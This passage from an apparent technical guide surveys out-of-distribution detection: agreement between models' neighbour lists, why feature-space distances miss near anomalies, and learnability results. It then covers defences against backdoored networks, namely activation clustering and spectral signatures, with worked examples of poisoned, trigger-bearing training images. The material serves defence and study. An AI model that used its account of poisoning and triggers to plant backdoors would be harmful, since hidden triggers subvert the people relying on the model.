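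A clear difference between the averages of two sets can still be a weak signal for single inputs. Suppose the overlap between two models' neighbour lists averages 0.5 on normal images and 0.4 on shifted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. With 1,000 images in each set, the averages are accurate to within about 0.01, so the difference between them is clear. But if the overlaps follow bell curves, a detector that scores single images by overlap has an AUROC of only 0.64. At a 5% false positive rate, it detects 13% of the shifted images.

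### Scoring one input by its neighbours

To score a single input, the engineer needs a set of normal reference examples and at least two models. Each model computes activations for the references and the new input, scales them to unit length, and lists the k references closest to the input. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, by Ma, Han and colleagues, defines the agreement between one model, called the anchor, and M − 1 others as

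NA(x) = average over the other models m of |N₀(x) ∩ N_m(x)| / k

Here N₀(x) is the anchor's list of neighbours, N_m(x) is model m's list, and the bars denote the number of references on both lists. An agreement of 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they share no neighbours, so 1 − NA can serve as an anomaly score.

Take three models, A, B and C, with A as the anchor, k = 5 and 1,000 numbered reference images:

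| | Ordinary image | Strange image |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in A | 3, 8, 12, 20, 31 | 5, 9, 14, 22, 40 |
| Neighbours in B | 3, 8, 12, 31, 47 | 9, 17, 33, 41, 58 |
| Neighbours in C | 3, 12, 20, 52, 60 | 2, 26, 37, 49, 63 |
| Shared by A and B | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Shared by A and C | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Agreement | (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 | (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1 |
| Anomaly score | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Two unrelated lists would share k/n of their entries on average, where n is the number of references. That is 0.5% here, so even the strange image's lists overlap more than expected by chance.

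The score doesn't depend on how many activations each model has, and the references need no labels. But with k = 5 and two comparisons, it can take only 11 values. If more than 1% of normal inputs have no shared neighbours, they tie for the highest score, and a threshold for a 1% false positive rate will probably flag nothing. Ma and colleagues use k = 50, which gives finer steps. Near-duplicate references raise the overlap without any real agreement between the models, so Koepke and colleagues removed them from their collections.

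The overlap also ignores how far away the neighbours are. Even an input that lies far from every reference has k nearest references, and these may happen to be the same across models. The distance to the nearest neighbours in a single model would reveal such an input.

### Finding a classifier's mistakes

An early use of neighbour agreement was to predict which of a classifier's answers are wrong. Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, compared a newly trained classifier with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as CLIP. Their score gives more credit for a shared neighbour if the foundation model ranks it higher. If the classifier's two nearest training images are first and third on CLIP's list, the score is

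(1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 4) / (1/log₂ 2 + 1/log₂ 3) = 1.5/1.63 = 0.92

The plain overlap for k = 2 would be only 0.5.

They used this score to adjust the classifier's confidence for each image without changing its answer. The adjustment rescales the class scores by a factor that depends on the agreement, and two of its settings must be learned from labelled validation images. Here, AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table compares the adjusted confidence with a version that applies the same factor to every image, regardless of agreement.

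| Classifier and test images | Without agreement | Agreement with CLIP | Agreement with CLIP and a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.781 | 0.890 | 0.928 |
| Transformer, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet sketches | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.792 |

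Checking agreement between models helped the ResNet-50 most on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and added almost nothing on ImageNet. Deng and colleagues also found that a foundation model was more useful if it could classify the dataset well by itself, using only nearest neighbours. Much of the gain may therefore come from the second model being better at the task. If it is much better, the engineer should consider using it as the classifier.

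With a reference set of only 2,000 training images, the method did better than the baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its results levelled off at about 10,000 to 20,000 images.

### Predicting agreement from one model

Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the agreement from the anchor's activations alone, which avoids running every model on every input. They used CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised image transformer, each in turn as the anchor, with the ImageNet training set as references. The correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.737 for CLIP, 0.746 for DINOv2 and 0.708 for the supervised transformer. These correlations mean that the predictions account for 50% to 56% of the variation in agreement.

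Part of that success could come from the anchor's neighbour list, which also helps determine the agreement. Ma and colleagues therefore used CLIP's activations to predict how well three other models agreed among themselves. The correlation fell to 0.578, but it still shows that CLIP's activations hold some information about which images other models will disagree on.

Without retraining, the predictor for CLIP became less reliable on unfamiliar images:

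| Test images | Correlation with measured agreement |
|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet classes (three sets) | 0.710 to 0.720 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.512 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.405 (satellite images) to 0.661 (aircraft) |
| ImageNet with the mildest noise | 0.726 |
| ImageNet with the strongest noise | 0.394 |

The predicted agreement is least accurate on some of the inputs that matter most for anomaly detection. A predictor trained only on normal images has had no examples of how models disagree on very noisy ones. Measuring the agreement directly avoids this problem but takes more computation.

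Ma and colleagues also tested whether disagreement indicates classification errors. On nine datasets, they ranked images by disagreement and by the error in a CLIP-based classifier's probabilities, then compared the two rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.18 means that the two rankings put 59% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For predicted disagreement, τ ranged from 0.08 on satellite images to 0.40 on food. Ma and colleagues suggest that the predictor did slightly better than the measurement because training averages out some noise. The association is too weak for disagreement alone to identify individual errors reliably.

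Predicting the agreement takes much less computation than measuring it. Once the activations were available, a prediction took 5.3 milliseconds per image, while using a fast search library to measure the agreement took 20.5. Peak memory was 9 megabytes for prediction and about 30 gigabytes for measurement. The predictor also saves the time needed to run the other models, which these figures don't include.

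### Comparing outputs instead

If the models are classifiers with the same classes, it is simpler to compare their answers. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, did this with 19 image classifiers, taking every possible pair. Checking only whether two models choose the same class discards a lot of information. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, they choose the same class but differ in confidence. The Hellinger distance measures this difference:

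distance = √(½ · sum over classes of (√p − √q)²)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for a class. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no class in common. In this example it is 0.26.

The anomalies were CIFAR pictures with 18 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. At the highest level on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.795 for disagreement about the top class, 0.835 for the Hellinger distance, and 0.829 for a single model's highest class probability. On CIFAR-100, the best measure of disagreement reached 0.801, compared with 0.782 for the better of two single-model scores. A second model added at most about 0.02 to AUROC. For language models, an ensemble of guard models (classifiers that judge whether a conversation is safe) has also given weak results.

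Outputs are easy to store and compare, and comparing them requires no reference set. But they contain only what the models' classes can express, and some models, such as DINOv2 in its original form, have no classes. Comparing neighbours can reveal differences that don't show up in the class scores, though some of these may not matter for the task.

A detector can also use several models without measuring whether they agree. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores each input separately in several pre-trained models and uses the most extreme score. If an input's p-values in three models are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.002, the detector uses 0.002. Each extra model adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for the combined score has to be set using held-out normal data. This method can catch an input that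 looks anomalous in every model, even if its neighbours are the same in all of them.

### Shared mistakes and cluttered pictures

Models can agree because they have the same blind spot. Deng and colleagues measured a classifier's agreement with various pre-trained models and found that models trained on the same data tended to give similar results, even when their architectures differed. Adding another model trained on the same images may therefore add little evidence. Deng and colleagues recommend choosing models of similar quality with different training data, which can be hard because datasets gathered from the web may overlap.

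Models may also agree closely on an input that is anomalous for the application because their training data included many similar inputs. For example, a user might send a selfie to the food classifier. Two general-purpose models were probably trained on millions of faces, and both might match the selfie to the few food pictures that show people. The detector would then accept the selfie.

False alarms are likely as well. In Deng and colleagues' examples, the ImageNet pictures with low agreement were often complex or showed several objects. One model might match an ordinary photograph of a crowded kitchen to other kitchens, while another matches it to pictures of kettles. Rare inputs cause a similar problem. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agreed less about uncommon English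 words than about common ones. The noise they infer is proportional to 1/√frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer has ten times as much noise. An engineer can check the false positive rate separately on cluttered and rare examples in the calibration data to keep such inputs from dominating the alarms.

Bangachev and colleagues also expect little agreement on inputs far from the training distribution, and note that some detectors that combine pictures and text already rely on this. Models may agree more on anomalies closer to that distribution. *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, a LessWrong post, repeated Huh and colleagues' analysis on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen to be out of distribution for ImageNet classifiers. The alignment trend persisted on these pictures and disappeared only on randomly generated images. According to the post,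 all the models misclassified the ImageNet-O pictures confidently and in predictable ways.

Some of that was inevitable, because an ImageNet classifier has no correct label for these pictures. The post's correlations describe whole datasets, so they don't show how many ImageNet-O pictures a detector would miss. But if the result holds for single inputs, checking for agreement between models would mostly catch random images, which one model is already enough to detect, and would often miss realistic pictures of unfamiliar things.

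## What distance in feature space cannot reveal

Realistic pictures of unfamiliar things are hard to detect with one model or several. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that a better distance measure can't solve this. Distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the operator wants to know whether the input came from a different source. A network trained only on normal data may not have learned any features that would show this.

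### How a dog ends up among the cats

Training lowers a classifier's loss by separating its classes, so a network for cars and trucks does not need a feature that distinguishes vehicles from animals. For a picture of a dog, the network's vehicle features still take some values, and these may match a truck's. The dog's point in feature space then lies inside the truck cluster. The Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and ViM's residual depend only on where the point lies, so each gives the dog a truck's score. Class probabilities don't help either, because the network computes them from the same activations.

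The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a network lacks a feature because training doesn't reward it. Networks keep a lot of information they don't need for their task. Kamoi and Kobayashi, for instance, found nearly all the evidence about house numbers in directions the classifier hardly used. So the argument shows that a detector isn't guaranteed to work, but experiments are needed to measure how often it fails.

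In the simplest of these experiments, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three classes of CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test pictures correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch 6.5% of the dogs, compared with 5% for flagging inputs at random.

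This example is extreme because cats were the only animals in the training set, and dogs look much like cats. A network also trained to tell cats from foxes might have kept features that separate cats from dogs too.

### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues tested how much of this happens in larger networks, using four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two transformers) and three OOD sets. The sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of classes outside ImageNet's thousand. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both normal and OOD images, which gives it information no real detector would have. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets from normal images. Li and colleagues call 1 minus its AUROC the irreducible error, attribute it to indistinguishable features, and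 treat it as a limit on every feature-based method.

Strictly speaking, the linear oracle's error limits only linear methods. If normal points fill a disc and anomalies form a ring around it, no straight line separates the two, so a linear oracle would do little better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is still a reasonable estimate of the limit in practice, because the oracle consistently beat the best of six ordinary scores when Li and colleagues compared them on ImageNet-OOD.

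Ordinary detectors also lose accuracy because the useful directions are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues measured this by finding the directions in which normal and OOD features together varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. On the transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle, so the features did contain the useful information, but the irrelevant directions had obscured it in the full distance.

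*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap on other kinds of data. Balachandran turned off some of a model's attention heads, measured how its representation of each input changed, and tried to detect held-out classes from those measurements. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. In the worst case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.882, while the detectors without labels all scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

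Balachandran also shows that a score near or below chance can result from a mistake in the benchmark. On a collection of scanned documents, his detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for detecting memos as out-of-distribution. But memos were in the data used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The dog experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its network never trained on dogs.

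### Why the useful directions don't transfer

Directions chosen using one set of sample anomalies may not help detect others. When Li and colleagues tested a small transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. House numbers and near anomalies also stood out in different directions on the CIFAR networks.

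A one-dimensional case that Li and colleagues use for a related point shows why this happens. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Scoring each input by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. If we know the anomalies lie to the right, we can use the value itself as the score, which gives 0.921. If the next anomalies instead centre on −2, distance still gives 0.855, but using the value itself gives only 0.079. Distance treats both sides alike, which is sensible when we don't know where the anomalies will be, but it is less accurate than a score chosen for the side they fall on.

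The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are fitted to normal data alone, don't solve the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved little or not at all on the plain distance for the transformers, and both did worse than the plain distance measured in well-chosen directions. Fitting the normal data more closely doesn't help either. With a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved even as the fit to normal images worsened.

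### Larger models, more data and sample outliers

Larger networks and more training data help. At a 5% false positive rate, thresholding the highest raw class score detected 19.6% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 55.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pre-trained on images from the internet. But the oracle improved only slowly toward perfect separation. Of the twelve networks tested, even ViT-G/14 had an irreducible error of more than 5%, and irrelevant directions added further error for the ordinary detectors.

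Pre-training may help partly because the pre-training data already includes the anomalies. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which some networks are pre-trained. In a comparison of 54 networks, AUROC jumped for the best of those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, although their ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The gain would probably be smaller for anomalies that resemble nothing in the pre-training data.

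More examples of the normal classes can even make detection worse. One approach flags inputs using the uncertainty in a classifier's weights. Li and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection got worse as they added training data. The extra data removed the uncertainty that the detector relied on.

Outlier exposure trains the network on sample anomalies as well. It adds a second term to the loss:

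loss = error on normal images + α · (distance of the predictions for outliers from equal probabilities)

The network thus learns to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers. The added term is a cross-entropy, and Li and colleagues set α to 0.5. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures from Tiny ImageNet classes as outliers, this improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance. For a driving system that has to recognise cars at night, this loss of accuracy outweighs the better detection.

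Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Three replies to the argument

Supporters of distance-based detection can reply that a broadly pre-trained network keeps many more distinctions than one trained on three classes. The results for ViT-G/14 support this up to a point. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) designed a harder test. They held out a random quarter of the classes in a single dataset as the anomalies, so that normal and OOD images differed in little except the label. In a dataset of facial expressions, the same face might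 appear in both groups. The table gives AUROCs for three approaches, including CLIPN, a variant of CLIP adapted to OOD detection.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance, trained without labels | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

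CLIPN did well on cars and food because web captions often name the make of a car or the dish on a plate. Captions with the word "angry" may go with a picture of a fist, which teaches a model little about angry faces. Broad pre-training therefore helps if it covered the distinction that matters, but an operator can't easily check this without examples of the anomalies.

Yang and colleagues also prove that detection must fail in one case, which they call label blindness. Suppose a picture contains two independent kinds of information, such as whose face it shows and the face's expression. If the training task depends only on identity, and the network keeps only the information the task needs, its features contain nothing about expression, so no score computed from them can detect a new expression. Real networks usually keep more than that, but the near-chance results for the network trained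 without labels suggest that a real network can come close to this extreme. That network learned only from small pictures in the dataset itself, however, so its results are weak evidence about large pre-trained models.

Another reply is that operators care about some shifts and not others, so a detector doesn't have to find everything. Li and colleagues accept the premise, since they regard the definition of OOD as the user's choice. Their example is a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how often each breed occurs would rate a typical dog about 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat, which is no use to someone looking for other animals. Yang and colleagues describe cases where a detector's gaps do no harm. A screening system meant to find any disease can safely classify a new disease as a known one, and a classifier of Second World War aircraft will never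 receive a new type.

This reply works best when the operator can name the shifts that matter and collect examples of them. But an operator who has those examples can train a classifier on them directly, as the oracle does, and has less need for a distance. A distance is most useful for anomalies that nobody can sample in advance, but without samples, nobody can check that the features are suitable for detecting them.

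Even a detector that misses most near anomalies finds some that might otherwise go unnoticed. How much this helps depends on which detectors the operator already uses. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the highest class probability on the same scale and added them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores come from the same activations, so both fail where normal and OOD features overlap. A distance probably adds more to a detector that uses other information, such as a guard model that reads the conversation itself.

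The evidence from Li and colleagues doesn't contradict this last reply. But it means that an operator can't treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that an input is normal, because the three-class network would have passed almost every dog.

### When a detector for every source can exist

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized the question of whether a better algorithm, given enough normal data, could detect anomalies from any source. The algorithm sees only normal examples and must produce a rule for flagging anomalies among new inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of paired normal and OOD sources if, for every pair, the rule's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows.

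Take one pair in which normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Half of each lies in the overlap from 0.5 to 1. A rule that accepts the overlap misses half the OOD inputs, and a rule that flags it raises false alarms on half the normal ones:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Error if the overlap is accepted | Error if it is flagged |
|---|---|---|
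| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The best rule depends on how common anomalies are. The training examples are all normal and look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can come close to the best error in both. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that detection must meet to be learnable. If α is the share of inputs that are OOD, then for every α,

lowest total error = (1 − α) · (lowest error on normal inputs) + α · (lowest error on OOD inputs)

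A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero here. The left-hand side is 5% when α is 10%, so the condition fails.

Switching to AUROC doesn't remove the problem, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a matching result for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Suppose one OOD source produces values only in the lower half of the normal range and another only in the upper half. A score that treats low values as anomalous has an AUROC of 0.75 on the first source and 0.25 on the second. Reversing the score swaps these two values, and we can't tell from normal examples which score to choose.

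If the OOD inputs instead lie between 2 and 3, a gap of 1 separates them from the normal inputs. A simple nearest-neighbour detector can then accept everything within 0.5 of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an input from that OOD source, and its false alarms disappear as the training examples fill the range from 0 to 1. It requires no knowledge of the source beyond the minimum size of the gap. Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and they leave near-OOD detection as an open question.

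Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study the case between these two, where the sources don't overlap but may be arbitrarily close together. Suppose two neighbouring training examples have the values 0.31 and 0.32. The space between them might contain more normal inputs or a narrow OOD source, and any finite set of examples leaves such spaces. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of non-overlapping sources. If 10% of inputs are anomalies, that is at least 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 10%. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a simple enough family of rules contains a perfect one.

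Further assumptions can make detection possible again. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish detectors that eventually work as they see more examples from those for which an engineer can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption | Does some detector eventually work? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of at least a known size | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
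| No overlap, and one source's density changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not always, in two or more dimensions | Not always |
| The same, and normal inputs have a density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | Not always, even if the width is known |

Smoothness helps because it keeps most OOD inputs away from normal ones. If the density of OOD inputs can rise only gradually from zero at the edge of the normal region, few of them can lie just outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like this.

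Normal data alone can't confirm assumptions that involve the OOD source, such as the size of the gap between the two sources. That gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. A photograph of a cat is never identical to one of a dog pixel for pixel, so the two sources hardly overlap as images. But the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks made them overlap in its feature space, and adding more cat pictures to the detector's reference data would not separate them.

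## Finding backdoors by clustering activations

The network that placed dogs among the cats had no dogs in its training data, so it was never trained to tell the two apart. A backdoored network does train on the poisoned examples, which gives the defender an advantage. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of trucks that contain a trigger and are labelled "deer". The network can fit those labels most easily by recognising the trigger, so its features should contain evidence of the trigger that a defender can use.

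A defender can use this evidence at different stages. Someone who holds the training data can remove the poisoned examples and retrain. A developer who downloads a finished model may not have the training data, and would then have to judge the model itself. The operator of a deployed model can screen each input as it arrives.

### Two routes to the same label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network's activations should differ when it gives two inputs the same label for different reasons. A network labels an ordinary deer "deer" because it recognises the features of a deer. It gives the poisoned truck the same label because it recognises the features of a truck together with the trigger.

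In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) add that training strengthens the difference. The trigger strongly predicts the label, so amplifying it helps the network classify inputs. Their detector failed on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak, but worked on many of the later layers.

The trigger can even outweigh everything else in the picture. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested poisoned traffic-sign networks on images that contained the trigger but no traffic sign. The networks assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the attacker's chosen class.

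Clustering activations to find backdoors relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in feature space. This assumption may not hold. Under full neural collapse, all training examples with the same label, including the poisoned ones, would have the same penultimate-layer activations, so clustering there relies on the spread that remains in practice. An attacker who knows about the assumption can also try to violate it.

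### Splitting every class in two

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method requires no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, then runs every training example through it and saves the last hidden layer's activations. On handwritten digits, detection was better with this layer alone than with earlier layers included. The defender then groups the activations by label and handles each class separately.

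The next step reduces each list of activations to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which is meant to find directions along which the activations vary independently. It worked better than keeping the directions with the most variance, and the results were about the same with six, ten or fourteen components.

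An algorithm called k-means then divides the class into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to judge the split. Chen and colleagues propose these tests:

- **Relative size.** If an attacker can have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a cluster with less than 15% of the examples is suspect. Clean classes tend to split more evenly.
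- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a point's average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the other, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. With a = 4 and b = 5, that is 0.2. The defender averages the scores over the class and treats a high average as a sign of poison, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The score is the number that receive their original label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison.

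Reclassification takes the most computation because it requires training a new network. It also reveals which class the poisoned images came from. The new network hasn't learned the trigger, so it classifies a poisoned image of a truck as a truck.

### A class with 500 poisoned images

Suppose the images labelled "deer" are 5,000 clean images of deer and 500 poisoned images of trucks. Suppose also that, after the reduction to ten dimensions, each group's activations form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the centres of the two clouds are 6 apart.

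The algorithm tries to make the total squared distance from the points to their centres as small as possible. Giving the poisoned images their own centre reduces the total by

(5,000 × 500 / 5,500) × 6² ≈ 16,400

Splitting the whole class in half along another direction reduces it by only about 0.64 per image, or 3,500 in total, so the better split separates the trucks from the deer. The small cluster holds 9% of the images, and the silhouette score is about 0.4. If a new network classifies 450 of the 500 removed images as trucks and 5 as deer, the reclassification score is 5/450, or about 0.01, and all three tests flag the cluster.

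With 50 poisoned images, about 1% of the class, giving them their own centre reduces the total by only 1,800, while splitting the class down the middle reduces it by 3,200. The algorithm therefore cuts the deer in half, and the 50 trucks end up in one of the halves. The class passes every test, because the halves are about equal in size, the silhouette score is about 0.06, and a new network would still recognise most of the removed deer. To get their own cluster, the 50 images would have to lie at least 8 standard deviations from the deer, compared with 2.8 for 500 images.

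If half of the class is poisoned, with 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 real ones, the algorithm separates them easily. But the two clusters are the same size, so the size test doesn't flag the class. The silhouette score still indicates two groups, but not which one is poisoned. Reclassification may flag both, because a network trained without the real deer would have learned the deer label only from trucks with a trigger, and would probably classify the real deer as some other animal. A person would have to look at the images. Chen and colleagues suggest making this quicker by averaging the images in each cluster or arranging them in a mosaic.

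A clean class can also contain two natural groups. Suppose a "pets" class has 9,000 dogs and 1,000 cats. If the network represents them very differently, the size and silhouette tests will both flag the cats. Reclassification is more likely to give the right answer, because a network trained with only the dogs in that class may still label a cat "pets". Deer photographs that share a small mark could be poisoned, or could come from one photographer who adds a watermark, so telling these cases apart requires some assumption about the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that, in general, detecting poisoned examples without any assumptions is ill-defined.

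### Results for activation clustering

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, traffic signs from the LISA dataset, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering the activations made no errors on traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of the source class poisoned, or on reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

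These results measure whether the two clusters match the poisoned and clean examples. Deciding whether a class is poisoned at all is a separate step, and the three tests did not perform equally well:

| Class | Split | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4, clean | 30% / 70% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Digit 4, poisoned | 15% / 85% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Warning signs, clean | 45% / 55% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
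| Warning signs, poisoned | 29% / 71% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Negative reviews, clean | 56% / 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |
| Negative reviews, poisoned | 9% / 91% | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The poisoned warning signs split in almost the same proportions as the clean fours, and their silhouette score was no higher than that of the clean warning signs. Only reclassification identified them. Across all ten classes in the comparison, reclassification scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so the method is worth the extra training.

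Backdoor detection still worked in experiments where a class contained natural subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy. They attribute this to the network having to distinguish the merged digits from 4, 5 and 6 but not from one another. Tran and colleagues' detector also worked on a merged class of cats and dogs. But networks often represent differences that their task doesn't require, and these experiments used small images and few classes, so a rare subgroup in a large dataset could still cause a false alarm.

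Once the defender has identified the poisoned examples, the safest repair is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Giving them their correct labels and continuing to train is faster. On MNIST with a third of the data poisoned, relabeling took 14 passes through the repaired examples, while retraining took 80 passes through the full data. Test error on a mix of clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35%, depending on the class, to at most 1.6%.

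### Scoring images along the main direction

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, give each image a score instead of dividing the class in two. For each class, the defender computes the mean activation and subtracts it from every example. The next step is to find v, the direction in which the centred activations vary most. The score of example x is its squared position along that direction:

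score(x) = ((f(x) − mean) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, because the target class is unknown, and retrains the network from scratch. From each class, the defender removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect. If they expect at most 500, they remove 750 per class. In a dataset with ten classes, at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed examples would be clean.

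The method works because a distant group adds variance. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two means are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the means. In the example with 500 trucks, ε is 1/11 and Δ is 6, so the variance along that line rises from 1 to about 4, making it the direction of greatest variance. The trucks then score about 31 on average, while 99% of the deer score below 9. Removing the 750 highest-scoring images eliminates nearly all the trucks and about 250 deer.

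With 50 trucks, the variance rises only to 1.35, but this is still higher than in any other direction. Spectral signatures would therefore find the poison in this idealised class, even though k-means does not.

Tran and colleagues prove that separation works under a stricter condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

For 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, this gives Δ² ≥ 66σ², so the condition holds when the means are at least 8.1 standard deviations apart. That distance rises to 15.7 for 125 poisoned images and 24.6 for 50. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the example with a distance of 6 shows. The guarantee is also loose. With 500 poisoned images, it allows up to 9% of the clean images to score above the dividing line and up to 9% of the poisoned ones below it. That could put about 950 images above the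 line, more than the 750 the defender removes.

The experiments used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In the main results, removal left at most 7 of 500 poisoned images for each of eight attacks. With 250 poisoned images, it left none in four attacks but 57 in the worst case. Even in that case, retraining lowered the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of these images that a clean network misclassifies. When the target was a merged class of cats and dogs, removal left no poisoned images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the data succeeded every time.

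### Whitening the class first

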